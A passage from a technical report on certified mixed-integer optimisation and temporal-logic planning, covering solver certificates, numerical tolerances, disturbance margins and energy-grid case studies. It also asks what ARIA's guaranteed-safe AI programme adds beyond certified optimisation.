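| Checking the certificate | 11.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Certificate size | 77 MB | 49 MB |
| Size without unnecessary lines | 34 MB | 15 MB |
| Size after compression | 10 MB | 5 MB |

Solving took about twice as long with certificates, but on the easier problems writing the certificate file took only about 7 percent of the time. Much of the slowdown came from having to use slower methods of calculating bounds. The averages also leave out the worst cases. SCIP solved 77 of the 107 problems without certificates and 53 with them, and in 17 runs the file reached the size limit. Some of these files were mostly redundant, and one shrank from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes.

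Exact solving became part of an official SCIP release in November 2025. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a solver that uses fast floating-point arithmetic wherever it can round in a safe direction, and calls an exact linear-programming solver only when necessary. On a standard collection of problems, with three runs per problem and a two-hour limit per run, the exact mode solved 161 runs and the ordinary mode solved 342. The exact mode was about 10 times slower than the ordinary mode overall, and 3 to 4 times slower than an ordinary mode restricted to the same features.

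The certificates cover only the program after presolve, so they don't show that presolve itself was correct. SCIP's presolve library can certify its own steps, but only for programs whose variables are all binary. For those programs, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) found that certification added 27 to 54 percent to presolve time. The tank's levels are continuous, so the library can't certify presolve for the tank. An engineer could switch presolve off, but that can make solving far slower, as it did in Kurtz and Lin's test. When cutting planes are on, as they are by default, users also have to complete the certificate with a separate script before checking it, according to SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode*.

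Szeider's program, Vorc, produces certificates with the help of an ordinary solver such as Gurobi. It first uses Gurobi to find the optimal solution, then runs its own branch-and-bound search and gets the multipliers from Gurobi at every branch. The multipliers are rounded decimals, so Vorc converts them to nearby fractions, corrects any small mismatch using the variables' limits, and checks the result exactly. A wrong answer from Gurobi can prevent Vorc from producing a certificate but can't lead to a false proof.

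On 69 generated problems that both methods certified, Vorc's certificates were on average 14 times smaller than SCIP's. On 223 standard problems with a one-hour limit, Vorc certified 21 and SCIP 33, with only 7 certified by both. Vorc's own search has no cutting planes or presolve. Szeider also notes that continuous variables linked by equations can require an additional exact solver to write down the solution. Temporal-logic planning problems typically have such variables, linked by the equations for the dynamics.

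Certification is more developed for programs with only binary variables, which could describe a robot on a grid. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* reports performance close to that of SAT solving. In the experiments where Gurobi made nine false claims, writing the proof added a median of 11 percent to the solve time, but checking it took about six times as long as solving.

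SAT solvers have produced proofs the longest. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the annual SAT competition has required them for about a decade. Proofs from SMT solvers must also justify arithmetic, and *Verifying MILP Certificates with SMT Solvers* (2023) lists Z3, cvc5 and MathSAT5 as able to produce proofs for linear arithmetic. Such a proof looks much like a VIPR certificate. In the earlier example with two deadlines, the SMT solver derived that the tank cannot be at 2 metres at step 4 and empty at step 5. The justification is again a sum of inequalities, since adding x(4) ≥ 2, x(5) ≤ 0 and x(5) ≥ x(4) − 1 gives 0 ≥ 1. For temporal-logic planning, SMT solvers currently offer the more established proofs, but mixed-integer solvers were often faster in the comparisons above.

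### Tolerances

Most users will run an ordinary solver, which accepts small errors. For example, it may treat a binary variable as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of one. Suppose the tank program uses M = 1,000,000, so that the constraint for step 3 is

x(3) ≥ 2 − 1,000,000·(1 − z(3)).

The solver can set z(3) = 0.99999 and z(2) = 0.00001. They add up to 1, as the rule requires, and the solver accepts them as 1 and 0. But the constraint then requires only x(3) ≥ 2 − 10 = −8, so the solver can leave the tank empty and report that the level reached 2 metres. With M = 2, the level could fall short by at most 0.02 millimetres. A small M therefore makes the answer more reliable as well as faster to find.

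Users can also tighten the tolerance. Szeider sets it to 0.000000001 for the multipliers he requests from Gurobi. With M = 1,000,000, that tolerance would allow an error of a millimetre. More thoroughly, users can round all the binary variables, fix them, and solve the remaining linear program again. SCIP's exact mode repairs approximate solutions this way, using exact arithmetic for the last step.

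The dynamics are constraints too, so the solver may violate them slightly at every step. In the tank, these errors only add up, but in an unstable system each error also grows. If the state doubles at every step, an error of 0.000001 per step becomes an error of about 1 after 20 steps. Whoever checks the plan should therefore recalculate the states from the inputs instead of using the solver's. If the recalculated trajectory has a robustness of a centimetre, errors of a few micrometres do not matter.

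A margin of this kind cannot confirm that no plan exists, so a certificate is needed. An exact solver and an ordinary one can give different answers when a program is close to the boundary between solvable and unsolvable, as *RPX* also notes.

### Between time steps

Raman and colleagues check their rules only at the sampled times and leave the relation to continuous time out of scope. Suppose the tank's level is measured once a minute, and the pump can raise or lower it by up to 1 metre per minute. If two successive measurements are both 3 metres, the level may have reached 3.5 metres between them, overflowing the tank.

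A limit on the rate of change gives a safe margin. If a predicate's value changes by at most L per minute and the measurements are Δ minutes apart, the value can drop at most L·Δ/2 below the average of two neighbouring measurements, because it must return to the second measured value by the end of the interval. An "always" rule therefore holds at all times if the robustness is at least L·Δ/2 at every measurement. For the tank's upper limit, this means keeping the measured levels at or below 2.5 metres. Measuring every 6 seconds would reduce the margin from 50 centimetres to 5, but the program would have ten times as many steps.

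If the pump runs at a constant rate within each minute, the water level changes linearly between measurements, and the tank's limits need no margin. The robot whose plan could skip over a half-metre table between steps needs a margin even if it moves in straight lines. At 1 metre per step, the planner should enlarge the table by half a metre on every side.

Nested rules also need a margin in time. For example, a rule might require the tank to reach 2 metres within the 5 minutes after every moment. A trajectory that is at 2 metres at minutes 0 and 6, and lower in between, satisfies the sampled rule because every 5-minute window that starts on a whole minute contains one of these times. But the window from 0.5 to 5.5 minutes contains neither. Requiring the tank to reach 2 metres within 4 one-minute steps fixes this, because the visits are then at most 5 minutes apart.

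### Disturbances

A plan that only just reaches 2 metres fails if a millimetre of water evaporates. If such disturbances have known bounds, the planner can **tighten** the constraints, or plan with stricter limits so that the real system still meets the original ones.

Suppose rain and leaks change the level by at most 0.1 metres per step. With fixed inputs, the margin has to grow at every step, as in the earlier leak example, and after 30 steps it would be the full depth of the tank. Feedback keeps the error small. If the controller measures the level at every step and pumps in or out the difference from the plan, only the latest disturbance remains uncorrected, so the error never exceeds 0.1 metres. The planner then has to

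- keep the planned level between 0.1 and 2.9 metres after the start
- plan to reach 2.1 metres instead of 2
- plan with at most 0.9 metres of pumping per step, which leaves 0.1 for corrections.

The guarantee covers every disturbance within the limits, but some tasks become impossible. The tank can no longer reach its target by step 2, because two steps of 0.9 metres give only 1.8 metres. When disturbances have no firm limits, the planner can instead limit the probability of a violation. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots whose own position is uncertain.

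Another approach is **counterexample-guided synthesis**, which Raman and several co-authors applied to STL in 2015. It alternates between two searches. The first looks for a plan that works for every disturbance on a list. The second looks for a disturbance that breaks this plan and adds any it finds to the list.

Suppose the tank starts empty and must hold between 1 and 2.2 metres at step 2, and a single burst of rain or leakage during the first step can change the level by anything from −0.5 to +0.5 metres. The list of disturbances initially contains only zero, and the plan that pumps least adds 1 metre. The first search finds that a change of −0.5 metres would leave the level too low, so the solver adds this case to the list and finds a new plan that pumps 1.5 metres. The final level is then between 1 and 2 metres for each of the infinitely many possible disturbances, so the second search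 finds no counterexample and the loop ends with only two disturbances on the list.

If the upper limit were 1.8 metres, a change of +0.5 would make the second plan fail as well. With all three disturbances on the list, a plan would have to pump at least 1.5 metres and at most 1.3, so no fixed plan works. A controller that reacts could still succeed by pumping 0.9 metres, measuring the level, and then pumping enough to raise it to 1.4 metres.

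The two final answers in this example are that no counterexample exists and that no plan exists. Such claims of nonexistence need certificates if a lot depends on them. The loop may also never end, because there can always be another disturbance to add. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* says that such methods avoid a large initial encoding but give up completeness.

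*Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) speeds up the loop by using a limit on how strongly the system responds to its inputs. If a disturbance makes one plan violate the specification by a wide margin, it also makes all similar plans violate it, so the solver can discard them together. The method also builds controllers that react to what the environment has done so far.

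When no controller can meet the specification against everything the environment is allowed to do, *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) proposes tightening the assumptions about the environment. In an example with a race against an opponent, the algorithm narrows the range of accelerations the opponent is assumed to use until a controller exists. The engineer then knows which assumption the guarantee needs, but the real opponent may violate it.

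### Planning again

In model predictive control, a valid plan now does not ensure that there will be one later. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 4 metres per second. The car can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, and it plans 2 seconds ahead. The only rule is not to hit the wall.

| Time | Speed | Distance to the wall | Distance needed to stop | Is there a valid 2-second plan? |
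|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m/s | 10 m | 8 m | Yes, even without braking |
| 1 s | 4 m/s | 6 m | 8 m | Yes, with full braking |
| 2 s | 3 m/s | 2.5 m | 4.5 m | No |

After 1 second, the solver still found a valid plan even though the crash was already unavoidable. The terminal set from the earlier sections fixes this, here by requiring every plan to end with enough room to stop. The plan without braking would then be invalid at the start, because it ends 2 metres from the wall at a speed that takes 8 metres to stop from. Full braking from the start would still be valid, because it ends 4 metres from the wall with only 2 metres needed to stop.

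A terminal set also protects against a slow solver. If the solver does not finish in time, the controller can continue with the previous plan and then follow whatever rule keeps the system inside the set, which for the car means braking. The system must be able to stay in the set under any disturbance within the assumed limits. The margins must also grow enough along the plan that the rest of the old plan is still valid after the worst disturbance.

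### The model

All of these guarantees apply only to the model. Engineers can treat the difference between the model and the real tank as another disturbance, but the margin of 0.1 metres then covers only some errors. If the tank loses 2 percent of its water per step, the error is at most 0.06 metres, and the guarantee still holds. If a worn pump delivers only 80 percent of its rated power, the error can reach 0.18 metres per step at the planned maximum of 0.9, and the guarantee no longer holds.

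Engineers usually estimate the largest error from measurements, but tests cannot prove that a larger one will never occur, especially in untested conditions. The controller can also compare each measured level with the model's prediction. A difference of more than 0.1 metres shows that the assumption is false, and the controller can then switch to a simple backup, such as stopping the pump and opening a drain. The alarm has to come early enough for the backup to prevent an overflow. The proof certificates in the GS AI proposal also depend on a world model, and people and societies are much harder to model than a tank.

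## What has been shown on buildings, microgrids and power grids?

Energy systems are a good place to test whether temporal logic adds anything to ordinary planning models. Linear models often describe these systems well, grid operators already rely on mixed-integer programs, and many of the rules involve time. For example, a grid code (the technical rulebook for equipment on a power grid) may require a plant to stay connected during a voltage dip and return to full power a few seconds later.

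### Heating a library

Raman and colleagues tested their encoding on a simulated building. Their model treats the building as an electrical circuit, in which rooms and walls store heat as capacitors store charge, and heat flows between them as current flows through resistors. They fitted the model to past measurements from a zone of the Bancroft Library in Berkeley. The controller chooses how much air the ventilation blows into the room, at a constant supply temperature, and plans 24 half-hour steps ahead. The room must be warm enough whenever someone is in it:

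G[0,24] (occ > 0 → T > T_comf).

Here T is the room temperature, T_comf is the comfort limit, and occ is 1 when the room is occupied and 0 otherwise. The program receives the timetable in advance. It minimises the total air flow as a proxy for the energy bill, so it does not account for changes in the electricity price during the day.

The software took 4.1 seconds to build the program and 0.15 seconds to solve it, which is fast enough for a controller that acts every half hour. Raman, Donzé and colleagues had already published the study in *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014), with a plot of temperature, occupancy and air flow over one simulated day. Neither version compares the controller with any other, such as a thermostat on a timer, so the study gives no evidence of energy savings.

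The model is also not quite linear, because the heat that the air brings in depends on the air flow times the difference between the supply and room temperatures, and both the flow and the room temperature are variables. The paper does not explain how the program handles this product. One exact fix is to make the heat q a variable in place of the air flow. If the air flow can range from 0 to a maximum, q can range from 0 to that maximum times the temperature difference (and the heat capacity of air), which is a linear limit. The total heat would then be a linear objective, but the total air flow would not.

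Other studies let the temperature leave the comfort range briefly. For example, in *Signal Temporal Logic Control*, a study of homes with solar panels, the controller switches heating and cooling on and off, and allows uncomfortable temperatures for a short, preset period so that the home can use more of its own solar power.

*Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) checks a simulated heating system instead of controlling it. Its rule is meant to correct any deviation from 20–25 °C within 5 minutes:

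G[0,10] F[0,5] (20 ≤ T ≤ 25).

In one of two runs, the monitor detected at step 13 that no heater setting could still bring the temperature back in time. An engineer could use such a warning to switch to a backup before the system breaks the rule.

### Balancing a grid with two areas

Raman and colleagues also simulated a power grid with two areas. A mismatch between supply and demand changes both the grid's frequency and the power flowing between the areas. The **area control error** (ACE) combines these two deviations into one number for each area. Normally, automatic generation control, a simple feedback method, adjusts the power plants until the error disappears. Raman and colleagues added a controller that requests extra power, with limits on its amount and on how fast it can change. In an early version of the study, *Model predictive control from signal temporal logic specifications*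 (2014), this power comes from buildings.

Whenever an area's error reaches 0.01, it has to fall below 0.01 again within τ seconds:

G(|ACE| ≥ 0.01 → F[0,τ] |ACE| < 0.01).

The objective minimises the sum of the squares of the extra power, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program. Raman and colleagues tried τ = 5 and τ = 10, and the simulated error met the deadline in both cases. They do not report the horizon or the solve time.

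They also show no run with automatic generation control alone. An earlier controller for the same grid model minimised the error itself, and a comparison with it could have shown how much extra power a deadline saves. The method's guarantee assumes an exact forecast of demand, which is a strong assumption because grids need this kind of regulation largely to handle unpredicted changes in demand.

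### Recovering from a short circuit

*Energy Storage Controller Synthesis for Power Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Xu, Julius and Chow, simulates two generators on a much larger grid, with an energy storage unit near each generator. A short circuit lasts between 0.19 and 0.2 seconds. Afterwards, neither generator may exceed normal speed by more than 10 radians per second. From 2 seconds on, both must stay within 2 radians per second of normal speed, or about 0.3 hertz, and their rotor angles must stay within 90 degrees of a reference. The controller aims to meet these limits over 10 seconds with the least use of storage.

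The equations contain sines and cosines of the rotor angles, so Xu and colleagues used gradient descent instead of a mixed-integer program. In the simulation without storage, the two generators fell out of step soon after the fault. With the controller, the storage units absorbed power for the first second or two, then returned some of it, and the system satisfied the rule. Longer faults required more storage power.

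Xu and colleagues also prove that the rule holds for every fault duration between 0.19 and 0.2 seconds. They calculate a region around a simulated trajectory that nearby trajectories cannot leave. The region for a 0.195-second fault covers all the possible starting states, so one simulation is enough to prove the rule for the whole range of durations, provided the model is right. Their comparison shows that the grid fails without storage, but not that this controller is better than a conventional storage controller.

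Related studies add wind farms. Xu, Julius and Chow give an example rule that requires the frequency to return to within 0.5 hertz of 60 hertz in 2 seconds, and to within 0.3 hertz in 20 seconds. *Provably Correct Controller Synthesis of Switched Stochastic Systems with Metric Temporal Logic* (2021) simulates a grid with nine nodes, a thermal plant, a wind farm and two storage units. To save computation, the method first leaves out the limits on the power lines. It then checks which lines the plan overloads, adds the limits for those lines and solves the problem again. Operations researchers often handle large sets of constraints this way, and the technique does not depend on temporal logic.

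*Secondary Voltage Control Via Demand-Side Energy Storage with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Taousser and colleagues, 2019) schedules a storage unit in a microgrid, a small local grid, so that the voltage at an important point recovers within a fixed time. *Synthesizing Distributed Energy Resources in Microgrids with Temporal Logic Specifications* uses model predictive control (MPC) to decide when devices should switch into a mode that supports the grid's frequency. These are yes-or-no decisions, so the program would need binary variables even without a temporal rule.

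### Data centres during a voltage dip

The most detailed recent application concerns data centres, which often switch to backup power when the grid's voltage drops. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 event in Virginia in which a fault on one power line caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect at once. A similar event in July 2026 reportedly involved about 3,000 megawatts. Losing this much demand suddenly can destabilise a grid that is already in trouble.

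Grid operators are therefore writing rules for how data centres must behave during a voltage dip. Suppose a data centre draws 200 megawatts and the voltage falls to 85 percent of normal. Under the rule the Texas operator ERCOT is developing, the data centre must stay connected but may reduce its power in proportion to the voltage, to about 170 megawatts. Within 2 seconds of the voltage rising above 90 percent, it must draw at least 180 megawatts again. The Danish operator Energinet lets the power fall to zero during the dip but then requires it to return to 80 percent after 5 seconds, 90 percent after 20 and 95 percent after 30.

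Wang and colleagues' program, SolVRT, expresses these rules in STL and combines them with a linear model of the data centre's internal power network. It builds on a new version of BluSTL, the fixed-step MILP tool in Sato and colleagues' comparison. The solver either returns an MPC controller for the batteries and backup power supplies or reports that no controller can comply. If none can, SolVRT identifies the conflicting rules and calculates the smallest change in equipment or workload that would resolve the conflict.

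The tests simulated a 200-megawatt data centre on a 140-node grid. Wang and colleagues report that SolVRT found controllers that comply, proved that compliance was impossible in some cases, and identified changes that would make it possible. They say earlier controllers for this problem could neither certify compliance nor show that it was impossible.

To prove that a data centre complies, the controller has to work for every voltage dip the rule covers, whereas a single dip that no controller can handle proves that it does not comply. A false claim that no controller exists could lead the owner to buy equipment the data centre does not need.

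### The same rules as ordinary constraints

An engineer could write all of these rules by hand in an ordinary planning model. The table lists the number of binary variables and inequalities each rule needs per time step, excluding the dynamics.

| Rule | Source | Binary variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm enough when occupied | Raman and colleagues | 0 | 1 if occupied, otherwise 0 |
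| Generators within their limits after a fault | Xu and colleagues | 0 | 2 in the first 2 seconds, then 8 |
| Minimum power during and after a known voltage dip | Wang and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| Area control error small again within τ seconds | Raman and colleagues | 1 per area | 3 per area |
| Temperature back in range within 5 minutes | *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* | 1 | 3 |
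| Temperature out of range for at most k steps in a row | *Signal Temporal Logic Control* | 1 | 3 |

The rules without binary variables are limits that change over time. Ordinary models contain many of these, such as a lower minimum temperature at night. For the library, the program needs T(t) ≥ T_comf only at occupied steps, which adds at most 25 inequalities.

Translating the library's formula mechanically is much less efficient. Raman and colleagues used their robustness encoding, in which the "or" implicit in the implication arrow needs two binary selectors at each of the 25 steps, and the "always" needs another 25. That makes 75 binary variables for a rule that needs none. The solver can probably eliminate many of them because the timetable is fixed, which may be why it still took only 0.15 seconds.

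The formula also wrongly rules out an empty, cold room under Raman and colleagues' strict convention, which counts only positive robustness as satisfaction. When the room is empty, occ is exactly 0, so "not occ > 0" has a robustness of 0. Replacing occ > 0 with occ > 0.5 solves the problem.

The rules in the lower half of the table all use the same encoding as the rule that the tank must keep reaching 2 metres, with one binary variable z(t) per step and one inequality per time window, except that each z(t) needs two big-M inequalities, one for each end of the permitted range. The temperature rule with the 5-minute deadline covers 16 steps and 11 windows, so it needs 16 binary variables and 43 inequalities. "Out of range for at most k steps in a row" means every k + 1 consecutive steps include at least one in range, so the same constraints encode it.

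*Signal Temporal Logic Control* says that traditional MPC, unlike its own approach, cannot include such time limits. This is true of MPC with only continuous variables. But on/off heating already needs binary variables, and an MPC program that has them can include the time limit with one more binary variable and three inequalities per step.

Whether a recovery rule needs binary variables depends largely on what causes the deviation. If a fault elsewhere makes the grid's voltage dip and the program is given a record or forecast of the dip, the recovery deadline falls at a known step, and "at least 180 megawatts from that step on" is a plain linear limit. The voltage inside the data centre also depends on what the batteries do, so the start of an internal dip isn't known in advance, and a rule about recovering from one generally needs binary variables.

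### Rules that are weaker than they sound

The recovery formulas for the temperature and the area control error permit more than their descriptions suggest. If the error is already small, "eventually small within τ seconds" is true immediately. The condition before the arrow therefore changes nothing, and the formula is equivalent to

G F[0,τ] |ACE| < 0.01.

This requires only that the condition hold at least once in every window. If each step of the temperature rule is a minute, a room that is between 20 and 25 °C only at minutes 5 and 11 satisfies the rule in all 11 windows, although it is too hot or too cold for 14 of the 16 minutes.

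A stricter rule would require the temperature to return to the range within 5 minutes and then stay there for, say, 10 minutes. In STL, this is F[0,5] G[0,9] (20 ≤ T ≤ 25) inside the "always" operator. In an ordinary model, z(t) can be treated like a power plant's on-off variable with a minimum up-time of 10 minutes, and the turn-on inequality then gives a tight formulation.

Writing the weak rule directly as constraints would not have prevented the mistake. In either notation, an engineer can find such gaps by using the solver to find the worst trajectory the rule allows, much as Sato and colleagues did for their driving rules.

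### Removing the binary variables

Power converters need new decisions far more often than buildings do, so slow optimisation is a serious problem for them. Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki used STL rules in MPC to manage heat in a hospital and to control a converter that turns alternating current into direct current. Their later paper, *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026), describes the resulting mixed-integer quadratic programs as hard to solve, especially when they are large.

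The new method uses Koopman operators, which describe a nonlinear system through quantities calculated from its state. For example, if each state is the square of the one before, the logarithm of the state doubles at every step, which is linear. Most systems would need infinitely many such quantities for an exact linear description, so engineers use a finite number and accept some error.

Hirose and colleagues use a linear model that predicts the robustness of the rule directly, so the program needs no binary variables for minima and maxima and becomes an ordinary quadratic program. They tested this method on the converter with rules for its current and voltage, and report that it takes less computation than MPC with STL.

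They prove that the Koopman operator predicts robustness exactly, but the program uses only a finite approximation of it. The program's constraints are also all linear, so they cannot express a rule like the tank's "eventually". For such rules, the program must either accept some plans that break the rule or reject some that obey it. The program is faster than the mixed-integer encoding but, unlike that encoding, is not exact.

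### Tests in real buildings

The experiments by Raman, Xu, Wang and their colleagues are all simulations. There is stronger practical evidence for building controllers that use ordinary temperature limits. *Towards Machine Learning-based Model Predictive Control for HVAC Control in Multi-Context Buildings* (2025) describes heating experiments in two rooms at Osaka University in February 2025. A new MPC controller and an existing one both kept the temperature in the required range during the target period, and the new one used slightly less power on average. The comparison covered only two days, so the weather or room use could explain the small difference in power. The temperature requirement is the same kind of rule as the library's and needs at most two inequalities per step.

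*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) tests another kind of comfort rule, a budget of kelvin-hours, in simulation and in a field demonstration. A kelvin-hour is a deviation of one degree for one hour. A budget of 2 kelvin-hours would let a room be one degree too cold for 2 hours, or half a degree too cold for 4.

If d(t) is the number of degrees by which the room is too cold at step t, the constraints are

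- d(t) ≥ T_min − T(t) and d(t) ≥ 0 at every step
- the sum of all d(t), times the length of a step in hours, is at most the budget.

A 12-hour plan with half-hour steps needs 49 inequalities and no binary variables. Standard STL would need an extra state to track the running total, as with the pumping budget in the tank example.

A kelvin-hour budget and the time limit in *Signal Temporal Logic Control* both give up some comfort to use energy better. The budget is easier to optimise because it is linear, but it allows many short deviations or one long, mild one. A time limit is better if the length of each deviation matters, for example because medicines spoil after an hour in a warm room.

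### Energy projects in Safeguarded AI

The British research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to develop AI with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists energy networks among the possible applications. The programme's energy projects include SAINTES at the University of Exeter and SAGEflex at the University of Oxford.

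SAGEflex aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding* (2025) explains that small changes in when these devices use power could free up as much energy as several large power plants produce, but that controlling so many devices centrally would be too complex. The project therefore uses **multi-agent reinforcement learning**, in which many software agents learn by trial and error to act together. According to University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, grid operators and companies have not adopted such methods because the methods lack safety guarantees.

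PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page of the research group that leads the project, lists three objectives:

- create test problems of different sizes and levels of difficulty
- build software for training, testing and comparing learning methods
- connect this software to ARIA's planned "gatekeeper", an AI system meant to ensure that other AI systems meet their safety specifications, and work out what grid applications need from it.

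The page names no temporal logic or other specification language. It lists two results from 2026, both of which use learning methods. GradMAP coordinates large numbers of devices while accounting for the grid's limits and uncertainty. The other result is a study of data centres that help stabilise the grid's frequency by limiting the power of their graphics processors in real time. The page reports no results yet from the connection to the gatekeeper, which is meant to provide guarantees.

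Wang and colleagues say that software controls on computing power act too slowly to help during a voltage dip, which can trip equipment within a fraction of a second. The data-centre result is consistent with this because it concerns frequency deviations, which usually develop over seconds.

Many rules for home devices would fit into an ordinary linear program. "The car has 30 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m." is one inequality on the total charge, and keeping a battery's charge between empty and full takes two inequalities per time step. A heat pump that must run for at least half an hour needs binary variables and the turn-on inequality. Scale is the harder problem, since a single program for one million cars over 48 half-hours would have 48 million charging variables.

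## Is a richer specification language what guaranteed-safe AI adds?

Most of the rules in the energy studies could have been ordinary constraints, so the case for a richer language must rest on other kinds of rules. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety specification to use probabilistic temporal logic, counterfactuals and hyperproperties. They contrast this with the reward functions that much of the AI safety literature uses to describe desirable behaviour, which typically cannot express such rules. They also call writing safety specifications "routine in automated controller design" and give collision avoidance for robots as an example.

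ARIA's first programme thesis, from 2024, defines specifications as predicates about counterfactual probabilities over trajectories. But its examples of early applications include balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains, where planners already use optimisation. Its list of useful proof types includes branch-and-bound certificates, citing Cheung and colleagues.

These statements are compatible with three views of what is new in guaranteed-safe AI. The first is that the specification language is new. The second is that nothing is new, because certified optimisation already combines a model, a rule and a proof. The third is that the work around the language is new, such as auditing world models, proving facts about neural networks and using AI to draft models and rules.

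### Probabilities and counterfactuals

ARIA's example specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI controller harms at least one person who would have been unharmed, under the same conditions, if the controller had done nothing.

This rule applies to each person separately. If a flood-barrier controller saves a thousand homes by flooding one farm that would have stayed dry, the event has occurred, even though the total damage is much lower. A limit on expected total damage would allow the controller to flood the farm.

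A mixed-integer program can approximate the rule with the sampling method described earlier. Suppose harm means the tank overflows, the pumping plan is fixed in advance, and the planner draws 30,000 random rain patterns. The outcome with the pump off does not depend on the plan, so the planner can simulate it beforehand, once for each pattern. The planner then discards the patterns in which the tank overflows with the pump off. Each remaining pattern gets one binary variable that records whether the tank overflows under the plan, and fewer than 3 of these variables may be 1. The counterfactual part of the rule therefore adds no binary variables.

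Because the solver fits the plan to these patterns, the plan needs testing on new ones. If the pump causes no overflow in about 30,000 new patterns, the true probability of an overflow is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence.

The rule also does not account for how severe the harm is. In the example, if the tank would have overflowed by a centimetre with the pump off, the rule permits a plan that floods the whole street, because the tank's neighbours count as harmed in both cases. To prevent this, the modeler would have to repeat the rule for several degrees of harm.

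The specification language of guaranteed-safe AI goes well beyond linear constraints, and it can express probabilistic and counterfactual rules more directly than a sampled mixed-integer program can. But for rules with time limits and linear predicates, mixed-integer constraints over bounded variables are just as expressive.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow neural networks as predicates for concepts that are hard to define by hand, such as "a pedestrian is in the way", judged from a camera image. Many networks consist of weighted sums and units that output max(0, a) for an input a. The inputs that such a network classifies as "true" form a finite union of polyhedra (apart from boundary points), so even this predicate can in principle be encoded in a mixed-integer program. The program could be enormous, and the network may still misclassify the image.

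*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives little weight to the choice of logic when it ranks specifications. The ranking runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts. Level 3 is a hand-written specification of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Level 6 is also hand-written but covers comprehensive properties that take a lot of effort to formalise. Levels 3 and 6 differ in how much the specification covers, and both could use the same logic.

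The near-term applications proposed for guaranteed-safe AI need only simple rules. They include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted locations. "Never synthesise a sequence on this list" is a plain safety rule of the form G φ. The hard part is proving that the machine obeys the rule even when someone tampers with the machine.

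### What certified optimisation already covers

For planning with a known linear model, guaranteed-safe AI adds little that is new. A mixed-integer program for the tank already contains a model and a specification, and a checked certificate can prove that no disturbance within the assumed limits makes the plan violate the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and such a proof would reach level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure relative to the world model.

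ARIA's criteria for early applications also favour problems of this kind. Experts should already understand the problem in principle, its behaviour should be predictable, and existing controllers should be available for comparison. The difficulty should come mainly from "a lot of moving parts". Two of the suggested applications, power dispatch and delivery routing, are standard problems in operations research.

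However, a typical planning model does not fully meet the definition of guaranteed-safe AI. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A delivery-routing model, for example, usually omits any accidents its routes might cause.

Learned controllers are a harder test. Consider a very small neural network that sets the pump's rate from the tank's level x:

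u = max(0, 2 − x) − max(0, 1 − x).

It pumps at full power up to 1 metre, slows down between 1 and 2 metres, and stops above that. Each max(0, a) is an output y that needs one binary variable p and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a
- y ≤ M·p and y ≤ a + M·(1 − p)

To verify the controller, the solver searches for a starting level between 0 and 3 metres from which the tank overflows or is still below 2 metres at step 2. None exists, and a certificate would prove this for all infinitely many starting levels. The search needs only four binary variables for the network, two per step.

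Certified optimisation can therefore handle some learned controllers, but the program grows quickly. A network with 1,000 such units, checked over 100 steps, needs 100,000 binary variables, and large language models are far too large for this method.

An engineer can also avoid proving anything about the network. ARIA's first thesis describes a design in which a verifier checks each action before the system takes it. The verifier must show that a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

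In the earlier example of the car and the wall, coasting for the first second makes the crash unavoidable, so if the network's output were to coast, the system would brake instead. This is the same reasoning as with a terminal set, and it works however complicated the network is.

A **neural certificate** would verify a learned controller without unrolling the time steps. One type is based on a supermartingale, which here is a function V of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

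For example, suppose a reservoir rises by 1 metre in a wet week, which has a probability of 1/3, and falls by 1 metre in a dry one. We want to bound the probability that it overflows at 10 metres before it runs empty. Let V = 2^(x − 10), where x is the water level in metres. V doubles in a wet week and halves in a dry one, so its average next value is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 times its current value. Since V is 1/128 at 3 metres and 1 at 10 metres, the probability of an overflow starting from 3 metres is at most 1/128, or about 0.8 percent, however many weeks pass.

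For complex systems, writing such a function by hand is infeasible, so ARIA proposes training neural networks to represent it and having a small, trusted program check the result. ARIA funds a project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. A mixed-integer solver might be able to do the checking. If both networks consist of max(0, a) units, the rest of the model is linear and the disturbance has only a few possible values, the solver can search for a state in which the average increases, and the search needs to cover only one time step.

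The method therefore adds something to planning with optimisation, but it comes from control theory and verification and does not depend on a richer specification language.

### World models and separate rules

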